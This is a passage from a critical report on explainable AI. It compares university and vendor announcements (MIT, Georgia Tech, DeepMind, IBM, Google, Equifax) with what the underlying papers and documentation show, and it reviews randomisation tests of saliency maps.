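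The team's clearest success came from changing how people used the explanations. They adapted a US Army review procedure so that participants predict a stretch of play, watch it, and then say what happened and why. People who followed this procedure found more of the AI's flaws and raised fewer false alarms than people who had only the same explanations. The team's first version had seven steps and needed a human facilitator, so it suits someone deciding whether to deploy a system but is no use to a passenger who wants to influence a decision as the car makes it.

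### MIT and the words behind a prediction

In October 2016, MIT News announced a working system in *Making computers explain themselves*, which promised a training technique that "would reveal the basis for machine-learning systems' decisions". The World Economic Forum republished the announcement in November as *Asking computers to explain their decisions* (2016).

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided the work between two networks. The generator reads a whole text, such as a beer review, and selects a few words, which the researchers call a rationale. The encoder receives only those words and predicts the rating. The two networks train together to minimise

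‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where *x* is the text, *y* is the reviewer's actual rating, and zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word *t* and 0 if it does not. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second long selections, and the third selections scattered across the text. Nobody tells the generator which words are good reasons. It learns only that some selections lead to better predictions.

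Unlike LIME and saliency maps, this design guarantees that the encoder cannot have used any word outside the selection. The guarantee does not cover the generator, a black box that processes the entire review and may have selected the words for any reason.

Under the heading "Validation", MIT News reported that the system agreed with human annotations 96% of the time on a beer's appearance, 95% on its aroma and 80% on its palate. The article said that if the system extracted the right phrases and ratings, it would have "identified the same basis for judgment that the human annotator did". But the annotators had marked only which sentences discussed each topic, such as appearance or smell, not the basis for any judgment. Lei and colleagues counted any selected word as correct, even "the", if it came from a sentence on the right topic. The generator had learned to find the relevant part of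 a review, and did so better than an attention-based model, which scored 81% on appearance. This result is useful, but it is evidence that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful to how the model made its predictions.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which Jaakkola later co-wrote, shows how the design can fail. It describes a generator that works out the answer itself and signals it to the encoder by selecting the first word of the text for one answer and the last word for the other. The encoder can then predict the answer perfectly from a single word that doesn't explain it. In a milder, real example from the paper, the 2016 model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no" from a review that compared a beer to swamp water.

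The same paper partly defends the original work. The 2016 model predicted ratings on a fine scale, which gives the generator more guidance than a choice between "positive" and "negative" and makes such codes less likely. When the researchers rebuilt the model to predict fine-scale ratings, 90.1% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 86.1% for the two-way choice.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes of this kind in trained models. They gave a separate network only the positions of the selected words and had it predict the model's decision. For the 2016 design, the network was right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, but did no better than chance on another task. They cautioned that this shows only that nothing stops the encoder from using the positions, not that it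 did so. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that predictions can leak into explanations in the same way in other methods that train a selector and a predictor together, and built a test to detect this leakage.

Researchers in the MIT laboratory that had produced the system then questioned whether anyone could understand the generator. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) replaced single words with synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". When the prediction stayed the same, the selected words still changed about 23% of the time in a model trained by the 2016 method, and about 34% of the time in a newer, more accurate one. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

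The problem has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a random tenth of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A network trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments can have held little real evidence. The predictor had learned accidental patterns, which did not carry over well to new reviews. In one example, which Liu and colleagues say they hand-picked, a model's entire rationale for a positive rating is a full stop.

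MIT's promise to reveal the basis for decisions was an overstatement. At the time it was unsupported rather than false, because the work showing that the selected words could act as a code came later. Treating topic labels as reasons was an error that anyone could have caught in 2016 by reading the paper.

### Georgia Tech's *Frogger* player

The gap between paper and announcement was wider at Georgia Tech, which in April 2019 announced an AI agent that generates explanations in everyday language "to convey the motivations behind its actions". It succeeded the 2017 *Frogger* project, whose researchers had described explaining the earlier agent's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior".

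For the new version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained the translation network on more than 2,000 real moves and remarks from 60 players, rather than sentences from a grammar. The network takes in the state of the board, the frog's position, the lives left and the latest move, and writes what a player might have said, such as "I had to move back so that I do not fall off". As in 2017, the researchers warned that these sentences "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent", a limitation they accepted to get quick, readable text. By this report's standard, Georgia Tech's statement that the sentences convey the agent's motivations was false when it was made.

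Georgia Tech also told the public that spectators "watched the AI agent play the videogame Frogger" and judged its explanations. According to the paper, human players made the moves, and the researchers fed those moves into the sentence generator. The 128 participants in the first study were therefore judging machine-written reasons for what people had done. They rated these reasons well above randomly picked remarks by the human players, but significantly below the best human remarks, which three researchers had chosen.

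Participants also rated whether each reason made them confident that the character could do its task, and the machine's reasons again did better than random ones. Well-written text thus raised people's confidence in a player that the AI was not controlling, so the study cannot show whether explanations make people trust a good AI more than a bad one.

The second study compared a generator that was given only the squares around the frog with one that was given the whole board. Of the 63 people counted, between 45 and 48 preferred the whole-board version on each of three questions. Georgia Tech said that people "appreciated the AI thinking about future steps". But both generators were describing the same human moves and neither had planned any of them, so the foresight was only in the wording of the explanations.

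The work is sound as a study of how people react to explanations, and Ehsan presented it that way. In the same announcement, Ehsan said the project was "more about understanding human perceptions and preferences" than about new technology. This qualification came near the end, while the headline described a system that "Explains Its Decisions to People in Real-Time".

The headline's version was the one that spread. Vice's *Scientists Created a Frogger-Playing AI That Explains Its Decisions* said that the agent explained the motivations behind its actions, and a news brief in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, referred to "explanations of the AI's analysis and decisions". The text of an earlier Quartz article, *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand*, was more accurate, despite a worse headline. It reported project leader Mark Riedl's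 explanation that the AI was predicting how humans would describe its situation, not directly saying what it was doing. The most accurate headline may have been Georgia Tech's own, for a 2019 episode of its *Tech Unbound Podcast*, in which the agent "Convinces Spectators It Knows What It's Doing".

Generated reasons still have defenders. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) argues that they are valuable because ordinary people can read them and use them to check an AI's output, but warns that the reasons a system gives may not be accurate.

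### DeepMind's map of the eye

DeepMind, Google's AI research company, had something more substantial to offer clinicians. It had worked with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the back of the eye and recommends how urgently a patient needs treatment. In *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018), DeepMind said the research "takes on" the black box problem by putting an easily interpretable picture between two networks.

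*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of two networks. The first was trained on 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues by hand on a few slices. It turns a new scan into a map with 15 labels for anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. The second network receives only this map, gives probabilities for various diagnoses and suggests one of four referral options. When a scan is ambiguous, several copies of the first network produce different maps, which a clinician can view.

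MIT's system also passed a selection from one network to another, but here people decided in advance what the map would mean. A clinician can compare it with the scan to see whether the network has marked fluid where there is none. The first network also learned from the hand-drawn outlines, not from whatever helped the second network to predict, so its training did not reward it for putting information in the map that only the second network could interpret.

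This step did not reduce accuracy. On 997 patients, the two-stage system and a single network that went straight from scan to referral each made the wrong referral 5.5% of the time. The two best specialists were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time when they worked from the scan alone. DARPA's "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability did not appear here, even though it was supposed to be strongest in image recognition.

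The map still explains only half of the process, because the second network is a black box. A clinician can see what that network received but not how it weighed the fluid against the scarring. DeepMind also presented the system's percentages as part of its answer to the problem, but they measure the system's confidence without explaining the reasons for it.

DeepMind was fairly careful, putting the system's "thinking" in quotation marks and calling the results early. Some coverage was less careful. Silicon Republic's *Latest DeepMind AI can spot more than 50 different eye diseases* reported that the design "overcomes" the black box problem, and the headline of KFF Health News' digest *Google's DeepMind AI Not Only Identifies Eye Diseases But Goes Step Further* (2018) ended with "And Explains Its Conclusions". By contrast, Axios' *Google-developed AI can read eye scans as well as humans*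 (2018) described the two steps plainly and said that clinical trials still had to follow.

DeepMind called the ability to scrutinise recommendations "critically important", but De Fauw and colleagues had only compared the system with eight experts. They had not compared experts who had the map with experts who did not. Six years later, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*. Thirty optometrists each assessed ten cases without AI, ten with an AI's diagnoses, and ten with both the diagnoses and the maps.

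### Where exaggeration enters

MIT's and Georgia Tech's own announcements claimed more than the papers did, while journalists added most of the exaggeration about the Oregon State and DeepMind work. Health researchers have measured whether exaggeration in their own field more often starts with press releases or with journalists, and their method shows how much work it takes to support a general claim about press releases.

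In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 releases on health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. In a replication, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) defined exaggeration as going beyond the article in the advice given to readers, in claims of cause and effect, or in applying animal and other non-human results to people. They summarise the earlier finding as a strong association between exaggeration in releases and in news. Exaggerated releases did not appear to attract more coverage, so universities may have gained little from them.

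An association cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, since an exciting result might tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. But it does make it harder to blame reporters alone. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that press officers are not solely responsible either, because scientists approve the releases.

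A similar study of explainable AI would need every relevant release from a fixed list of institutions and years, along with the paper and news stories for each. Coders would also need rules suited to the subject, such as recording whether a release says a system "explains its decisions" when the paper tested only whether people liked the text, or whether a result from a game has become a claim about cars. A grant announcement like Oregon State's does not accompany a paper, so coders would have to compare it with the proposal or leave it out.

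### "XAI In the News"

In his November 2017 DARPA update, Gunning followed a slide on the need for explainable AI with one headed "XAI In the News", which showed 14 headlines from April to November of that year. They included "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI" and "How AI detectives are cracking open the black box of deep learning". Five of the 14 named DARPA, and two of those were about teams joining its programme.

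Their position on the slide made these stories look like independent evidence of public concern and demand, though nothing on the slide stated that they were accurate or proved anything. Some of them existed because DARPA had announced a programme and handed out grants, which made them part of its own publicity. The Scientific American article was also on the list, and two of the experts in it were Gunning and Fern.

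The press was also reporting doubts about explanations at the time. In June 2017, the month of Oregon State's announcement, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, spoke at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017) reported his argument that people often decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that it "may not be the true explanation". He suggested that machine learning might work similarly, with one system trained to give an answer and another trained to explain it. The *Frogger* researchers had already published a system of that kind.

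Norvig gave the example of an applicant who is refused a loan and told that the collateral was too small. That may be true, or the real reason may be skin colour, and the explanation alone is not enough to tell which. Examining decisions in many cases can reveal a bias that no single case shows. Norvig also suggested changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes. He thought explanations were good to have but needed to be backed by other checks.

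Norvig worked for Google, so he had an interest in rules that would leave the company's models closed. The argument about loans still applies to any explanation that nobody has tested for faithfulness. The alternative is limited, however, because checking thousands of decisions requires access to them. A bank or a regulator could check them, but an applicant who has been refused a loan sees only one decision and whatever reason the bank chooses to give.

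## What vendors advertised and what their documentation said

In 2018, IBM and the credit bureau Equifax each announced software that would give banks reasons for a model's decisions. Google Cloud released its own explanation tools in November 2019. The companies or their staff wrote technical accounts of all three products, so readers can compare the marketing claims with what the software computed.

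### IBM and the black box

IBM (2018) announced a cloud service on 19 September 2018 under the headline "IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI". IBM said the service "explains how AI makes decisions - as the decisions are being made" and would work with models built in Amazon's and Microsoft's tools as well as IBM's own. It said explanations "in easy to understand terms" would show which factors had weighed for or against a decision, and dashboards would let business users manage AI with less help from specialists. In its German release the same day, IBM (2018) went a little further, promising that the explanations would clearly show all the factors.

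Neither release named a method. The best evidence from the time is in Computerworld's *IBM claims new tool can ‘explain AI’ and detect bias*, where IBM's Jason Leonard said that the explanations came from "an analysis of inputs and outputs". That describes a post-hoc method that tests a model from outside, such as LIME, but other methods also fit. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Models* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, December 2018) presented one that needs only the probabilities a model returns for chosen inputs. Ruchir Puri, a co-author and the chief architect of IBM's Watson products, had written a company blog post for the September launch. Neither Leonard's remark nor the paper, which came three months after the launch, establishes which method the 2018 version used.

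IBM named its methods in later documentation for Watson OpenScale, which has the same "explain a transaction" screen that IBM showed Computerworld in 2018. *Explaining transactions*, an undated manual page, lists LIME and contrastive explanations. LIME typically uses 5,000 altered copies of a customer's data, while contrastive explanations estimate how much the inputs would have to change to produce a different outcome. *Explaining model transactions*, also undated but probably newer, adds SHAP.

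On both pages, IBM writes that "in an ideal setting" the features LIME ranks highest are the ones that matter most for that decision. It doesn't explain on either page what would make a setting ideal. The factory with two generators is not an ideal setting, because no weighted sum can express its rule.

These methods cannot support the headline. The software compares a model's outputs on thousands of altered copies to estimate which inputs mattered, without looking inside the model. Computerworld reported in launch week that the tool "doesn't quite explain the decision-making process in human terms". By the standard set out earlier, "breaking open" was false when made if IBM meant it literally, because IBM's own representative described something else. The promise to show which factors weighed each way was closer to the truth, as long as the user knew that the weights were estimates.

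IBM also overstated what the software let a user do when it advertised explanations "as the decisions are being made". It used the phrase to explain "runtime", the period when a model is in use. According to the manual, the user opens a list of recorded transactions, picks one and clicks "Explain". This lets a claims handler examine a decision after the model has made it, but not intervene while the model is making it.

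A business user without "specialized AI skills" would also struggle with the word "importance", which has nearly opposite meanings in different parts of the product. In LIME, an important feature is one that strongly affects the output. IBM writes in the manual that the most important features in a contrastive explanation are those "where the model is least sensitive", because they would have to change the most. An applicant who mistook the contrastive list for the LIME list would start with the changes least likely to help.

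The explanation also depends on settings that the customer's staff control. According to IBM's *Configuring explainability*, they must choose either SHAP or LIME to explain single decisions. If they choose SHAP, they can change the background data used as the baseline and generate the explanation again. For a table of customer data, the screen then shows the three features that influenced the result most in each direction, although the German release had promised all of them. A bank could therefore get two different explanations of the same refusal even when the software worked correctly, and the applicant would see whichever one the bank passed on.

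IBM made a sounder claim about record-keeping. AIwire (2018) describes a feature that logs every prediction by every version of a model and tracks the data used for training, and IBM offered it as help with the General Data Protection Regulation. Such a log records facts that an auditor can check without trusting any explanation method. But IBM sold the log and the explanations as one package, so a buyer could easily have assumed that the explanations were as reliable as the log.

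IBM aimed the explanations at customers and regulators as well as developers. In documentation quoted by Computerworld, it wrote that if a customer or regulator asked for the reasoning behind a conclusion, "the lender can easily explain how the model contributed to the decision". Burt (2018), in *How New IBM Cloud Service Will Detect Bias in AI*, quoted Puri's example of a claims adjuster who has to tell a driver why an automated system rejected a claim. Two months later, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argued that simplified models of a complex system are useful for teaching "trained professionals" how it decides and how it might break, but are harder to give someone as an explanation. IBM's own researchers took a similar view. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) wrote that citizens, regulators, domain experts and developers need different kinds of explanation, and they released a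 free toolkit with eight methods.

### Google Cloud and the end of an era

Google Cloud launched Explainable AI on 21 November 2019. In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Frey (2019) said that it "helps humans understand how a machine learning model reaches its conclusions". Its AI Explanations component scores each input's contribution to the output. The Register's *Explain yourself, mister* described an example from the documentation of the time, in which a network predicts how long a bicycle ride will last and the software scores the influence of the temperature, the day of the week and the start time.

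Andrew Moore, who led the division's AI work, was less restrained in a BBC interview, reprinted by LMD as *Google tackles the black box problem with Explainable AI*. He said that Google was releasing tools it had built for its own systems and that "the era of black box machine learning is behind us". Asked how the tools worked, he gave a fair lay account of attribution, using the example of a network that estimates how fast a person is walking into a shop. One can ask whether the estimate would have changed without the colour of the person's shirt, and many such comparisons show what the network relies on. He described the network as asking itself these questions, but separate software runs the comparisons.

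The interviewer then asked whether Google had completely solved the problem or was only shining some light into the box. Moore replied that the tools helped data scientists diagnose a model, but "we have not got to the point where there's a full explanation". He also said that nobody responsible would release a safety-critical system with explanations as its only safeguard. His sentence about the end of an era was therefore false when he said it, and he corrected it within minutes. He must have known of the doubts in the field, since TechCentral.ie had reported those of Peter Norvig, Google's own research director, two years earlier.

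At the same London event, Moore told The Register that explainability was "not a panacea", and he gave the best example of what the tools could do. Google had trained a model to find lung cancer on chest X-rays, and it did better than the developers thought possible. The explanation software showed that the model had learned to look for the light marks a doctor had made around the suspected tumour on many of the positive training images. Google pulled back the launch. Moore was describing his own company's product and gave no numbers, but he was also admitting that Google had nearly made a serious mistake. The developers knew what a plausible result looked like and were already suspicious, which is when a list of influential pixels is most useful.

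Frey wrote in her post's paragraph on limitations that the scores reflect the patterns the model found in the data but "don't reveal any fundamental relationships" in the population or the application. If a lending model relies on postcodes, for example, a high score for the postcode doesn't mean that where people live causes them to default. This limit is real, but it concerns what the scores reveal about the world. The paragraph did not discuss how well the scores describe the model, which the product promised to explain.

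Google also published a 27-page white paper on launch day, covering the methods and their appropriate uses and written mainly for model developers and data scientists (Smolaks, 2019, *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit*). Moore said that Google had asked all users to read it and that it covered many of the dangers, including confusing correlation with causation.

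The frankest list of limits is in Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, which covers the product under a newer name. Google Cloud last updated that page in September 2025, so it can't show what a customer read in 2019, although it refers readers to the white paper for detail. On it Google states that:

- the scores only approximate Shapley values, and "could change dramatically" when a developer makes the approximation more precise;
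- they measure an effect relative to a baseline, and may change significantly with a different one;
- they cannot show on their own whether a model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality;
- XRAI, one of the two methods for images, does not work well on low-contrast pictures such as X-rays, for which Google recommends the other.

Read alone, the launch post would have given a different impression. It quoted the broadcaster Sky as saying that its data scientists could now "build models with confidence", although the scores can't establish that a model is sound.

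Google overstates what a score can show in one sentence of this otherwise careful page, writing that a score "merely shows that the model is or is not using the feature". The generator example contradicts this, because a generator that the model relied on scored 0 with one baseline. An auditor who trusted the sentence might wrongly conclude that a model does not use a feature.

### Equifax and the reasons for a refusal

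Equifax changed the model instead of adding an explanation afterwards. US lenders must give the main reasons when they turn someone down, a duty that did not come from the publicity about explainable AI. They usually give these reasons in standard phrases called reason codes, such as "number of collections". *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act among the laws that may require a lender to document its models.

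With a traditional scorecard, the reasons are easy to work out. For each input, the lender takes the gap between the applicant's value and the best possible value and multiplies it by that input's weight. Suppose each debt in collection takes off 20 points and each recent credit inquiry takes off 6. An applicant with three collections and five inquiries loses 60 points for collections and 30 for inquiries, so collections are listed first. The industry calls this method "points below maximum".

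It fails in an ordinary neural network, where each input affects the score along many paths and may raise it at some values and lower it at others. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues give an example from high-risk car loans in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. Their unconstrained network gave people higher scores the more money they had overdue, because it had picked up accidental patterns among overlapping inputs. A lender can't use that relationship to advise applicants on how to raise their scores.

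Equifax's product, NeuroDecision, rules this out during training. Analysts first use the data to determine which way each input should push the score. Training then forces the input's combined effect, over all its paths, to run in that direction for every consumer, a constraint known as monotonicity. The best value of each input is therefore always at one end of its range, and the lender can again measure how many points an applicant lost by having a different value.

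The constraint also gives Shapley values a sensible baseline. McBurnett and colleagues consider an applicant who scores 600 on a scale that runs to 850. If the baseline is the average score of 675, the applicant's Shapley values add up to −75, with some inputs raising the score and others lowering it. These values describe how the applicant differs from the average customer, but they don't explain a refusal well. If the baseline is the best value of every input, the Shapley values add up to −250. In a constrained model each of them is a loss, so the largest losses can serve as the reasons for a refusal.

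The monotonicity constraint guarantees that moving an input in the stated direction, with everything else fixed, will not make the score worse. This is useful, but it does not determine the size of each effect. The generator rule is monotonic, since a failure can only raise the output, yet its scores still depended on the baseline. The constraint also does not make the network as a whole readable.

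### Testing the Equifax claims

The main evidence for NeuroDecision comes from McBurnett and colleagues, who all worked for Equifax. They built research models that the company did not deploy, and compared the reasons from a NeuroDecision network with those from a simpler "proxy" model meant to explain the network. The two lists for one consumer were as follows.

| Rank | Reason from the model that set the score | Reason from the proxy |
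|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of collections | Bankcard utilization |
| 2 | Too little information on mortgage accounts, or none held | Number of collections |
| 3 | Age of bankcard accounts | Age of bankcard accounts |
| 4 | Percentage of accounts at credit unions | Age of revolving account activity |

A consumer who followed the proxy's advice would pay down a card balance that was not among the four main reasons for the lower score. The proxy's and the network's lists of reasons differed in content or order for 95% of consumers. Among those the network scored at 400, the proxy's scores ranged from 348 to 563.

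This is good evidence against that proxy, which was unfaithful in a way that could cost people money, but weaker evidence against explanation software in general. The proxy was a single logistic regression for the whole population, and McBurnett and colleagues apparently trained it to predict defaults rather than imitate the network's scores. LIME, which imitates the black box only near one person's data, might have done better. The 95% also includes lists with the same four reasons in a different order, although McBurnett and colleagues say that US rules make the order matter.

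McBurnett and colleagues' most striking figure is even weaker evidence. They report that 99.79% of the reasons from an unconstrained network differed from NeuroDecision's in order or content. But the two models scored people differently, so their reasons should differ too. When SHAP listed an odd reason for the unconstrained network's score, it may have been describing an odd model accurately. They call such explanations "nonsensical", which is a complaint about plausibility, not accuracy. They nearly concede this in their conclusion, where they write that the problem lies in how a model is built, not in how it is explained.

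The comparison is also relevant to whether explainable models must be less accurate. On loans to 45,000 customers of a European lender, a NeuroDecision model with 30 inputs scored 0.421 on the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. An unconstrained model with 80 inputs scored 0.424. Rudin would have predicted such a tiny difference for data of this kind.

When Equifax launched the product in March 2018, it called it the first "regulatory-compliant" credit-scoring system based on machine learning and said that regulators and industry experts had reviewed it (Equifax, 2018). The release names no regulator and doesn't report what any of them concluded, so the reported review doesn't establish that they approved the product. Whether a refusal notice complies with the law also depends partly on what the lender puts in it. The public record didn't support the compliance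 claim when Equifax made it, but doesn't show that it was false. McBurnett and colleagues cite a 2021 request from US regulators for information on how financial institutions use AI, so regulators were still gathering evidence on the subject three years after the launch.

The claim to be "first" is just as hard to check, because it depends on what counts as a machine-learning system and what counts as a review. Others had certainly worked on the problem, and McBurnett and colleagues cite a 2009 article by Hand and Yu on justifying refusals with new scorecard technologies. Equifax staff had presented NeuroDecision at a conference in Edinburgh in 2015. By February 2020, Equifax (2020) had softened the wording to "among the first".

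In the same release, Equifax criticized competitors who "claim to use xAI" but rely on proxies or averages, and warned that this could harm consumers. Its own test of a proxy supports the warning, but the release named no competitors and gave no evidence of what they did. The release also promised each consumer "logical, actionable explanations", but some of the reasons in the table are hard to act on. Consumers can pay off a collection, for example, but can only wait for a bank card to get older.

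Equifax still had the best grounds of the three companies for saying that it could explain a score. The reasons it gave came from the model that set the score. A constraint guarantees their direction, and anyone with access to the model can test that constraint. Equifax's overstatements were mostly about regulators and rivals.

### How the caveats disappeared

The companies were selling to executives who wanted reassurance about AI. IBM's launch release included results from a survey of 5,000 executives, in which 60% feared liability and 63% said they lacked the skills to manage AI. *Google Rises to AI Explainability Challenge* (Vizard, 2019) reported Frey's view that many organisations were abandoning AI projects because they could not document how their models worked. The caveat "in an ideal setting" would not have reassured these executives, and it appeared in a manual for people whose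 employer had already bought the product.

Small edits also softened some of the wording. In the text that Smolaks quoted from, Google promised to be transparent about how its methods work "(or when they don't!)". On Google's site, the sentence instead ends with a promise to be transparent about "limitations".

Some outside writers dropped the caveats that vendors had kept. BigDATAwire's *Real Progress Being Made in Explaining AI* (2019) reported Moore as saying that Google's approach made the explainability problem "essentially moot", which he had expressly denied in the interview it quoted. The same article noted that the tools worked only with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and only on Google's servers, so they could not be used on many black-box models. It also cited Jay Budzik of Zest AI, a competitor, who said that Google's method had shortcomings on systems that combine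 neural networks with decision trees, which lenders use. TOP500's *IBM Introduces Software to Alleviate AI Bias* attributed the ability to explain decisions to IBM's free fairness toolkit, which was a different product. In *IBM Watson OpenScale*, a brief that IBM hosted on its own site, the analysts Howard and Howard (2019) repeated that a business could explain any decision to a customer or regulator. They declared themselves "very impressed" and named no method or limit.

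The overstatement was avoidable, since two outlets reported the limits of Google's Explainable AI from the same launch material everyone else had. TechHQ's *Google’s Explainable AI to help decypher black box machine learning* printed Moore's boast and his qualifications in the same short article. DevClass called Google's scores "a far cry from an explanation in layman's terms" and said they would make sense mainly to the people who had built the model.

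The vendors' best defence is that they built tools for developers and published the limits. This is mostly true of Google. It released the white paper on the day of the launch, Moore described the product to The Register as "a diagnostic tool to help a knowledgeable data scientist", and in the X-ray case such a person used it well. The one exception is a senior executive's most quotable sentence, which was untrue.

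The defence does not work for IBM, because it advertised the service as a way for business users to rely less on specialists and for lenders to answer customers and regulators. A customer who gets a misleading score in a letter cannot run another test, as a developer could. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, an otherwise favourable guide to these methods for practitioners, warns in a later revision that explanations can be misused as "faulty safeguards for harmful black-boxes".

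Regulators' guidance on explanation was worded more modestly than the advertising. In *Explaining AI decisions part 2*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells technical teams how to choose a model that is interpretable enough for its use. For black boxes, it describes supplementary tools that "extract elements of the model's workings", wording that would also have suited an IBM headline. The ICO wrote the guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions, not for companies that advertise explanation software, and it is not a statutory code. A lender that believed a vendor's headline would get no protection from the guidance, but could learn from it that choosing the model comes before explaining it.

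## Whether the explanations matched the models

The vendors' manuals described what their software computed, but buyers couldn't tell whether the explanations matched the model in use. From 2018, researchers checked this by changing the model, the data or the explanation and seeing whether the other parts changed as they should.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

A network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the saliency map unchanged, the map does not depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

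The weight test randomised the layers of a trained image classifier one after another, starting at the output end, and compared the map after each step with the original. The label test trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". Such a network can match more than 95% of its training images to their shuffled labels by memorising them, but on new images it does no better than guessing. A map that explains how images relate to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

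Most of the methods they tested are refinements of the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which marks the pixels where a tiny change would alter the score most. Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it works back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Grad-CAM works from the last layer that still keeps the layout of the picture, so its maps are coarse patches. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients compares the image *x* with a baseline x̄, such as an all-black image, and computes

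(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

where S is the network's score for the class. In words, it averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from the baseline, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's distance from its baseline value.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the weight test their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Those maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a network.

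Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. But the randomisation had scrambled the plus and minus signs of the pixel scores, and when the researchers included the signs in the comparison, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The bird stayed visible partly because the formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value, whatever the network does. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map even if the network has learned nothing.

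Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at a saliency map is a poor way to judge it, because an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a real explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of the debate, counts only two of the methods they tested as fully passing.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Later researchers accepted the principle but doubted that the tests could separate good methods from bad ones. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps can then match even if the method works perfectly.

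Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed this version of the test. They judged this from example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues distrusted as evidence, but in this task Yona and Greenfeld knew which photograph the network needed. They concluded that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed.

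Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how researchers measure whether a map has changed. A common measure, structural similarity, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method produces random noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A worthless method therefore gets an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to be noisy, which may be part of the reason they did well.

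Binder and colleagues also ran a test that changes the picture instead of the network. They blurred one patch after another and checked how closely the change in the network's output followed the scores in the map. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method some of the researchers had helped invent.

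Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should partly survive when someone randomises the top of a network. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, trained or random, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark in both cases. Some networks also have connections that carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in one of these, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, which suggests that the network had not changed much and that its map shouldn't have either.

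Tests on chest X-rays reversed part of the original ranking. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, randomised a network trained to find collapsed lungs and another trained to find pneumonia. A method passed if its map changed at least as much as maps typically differ between two patients. Guided backpropagation passed for both conditions, while plain gradients failed for collapsed lungs.

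This dispute did not produce a dependable list of good and bad saliency methods, since which methods pass depends on the task, the network and the measure of similarity. The warning against judging a map by eye held up better. Neither group of critics argued that a map is faithful because it looks sensible.

### Heat maps and radiologists on chest X-rays

Doctors who see a heat map on an X-ray are likely to think it shows where the disease is. Researchers can test how well it localises disease by comparing it with the area radiologists mark.

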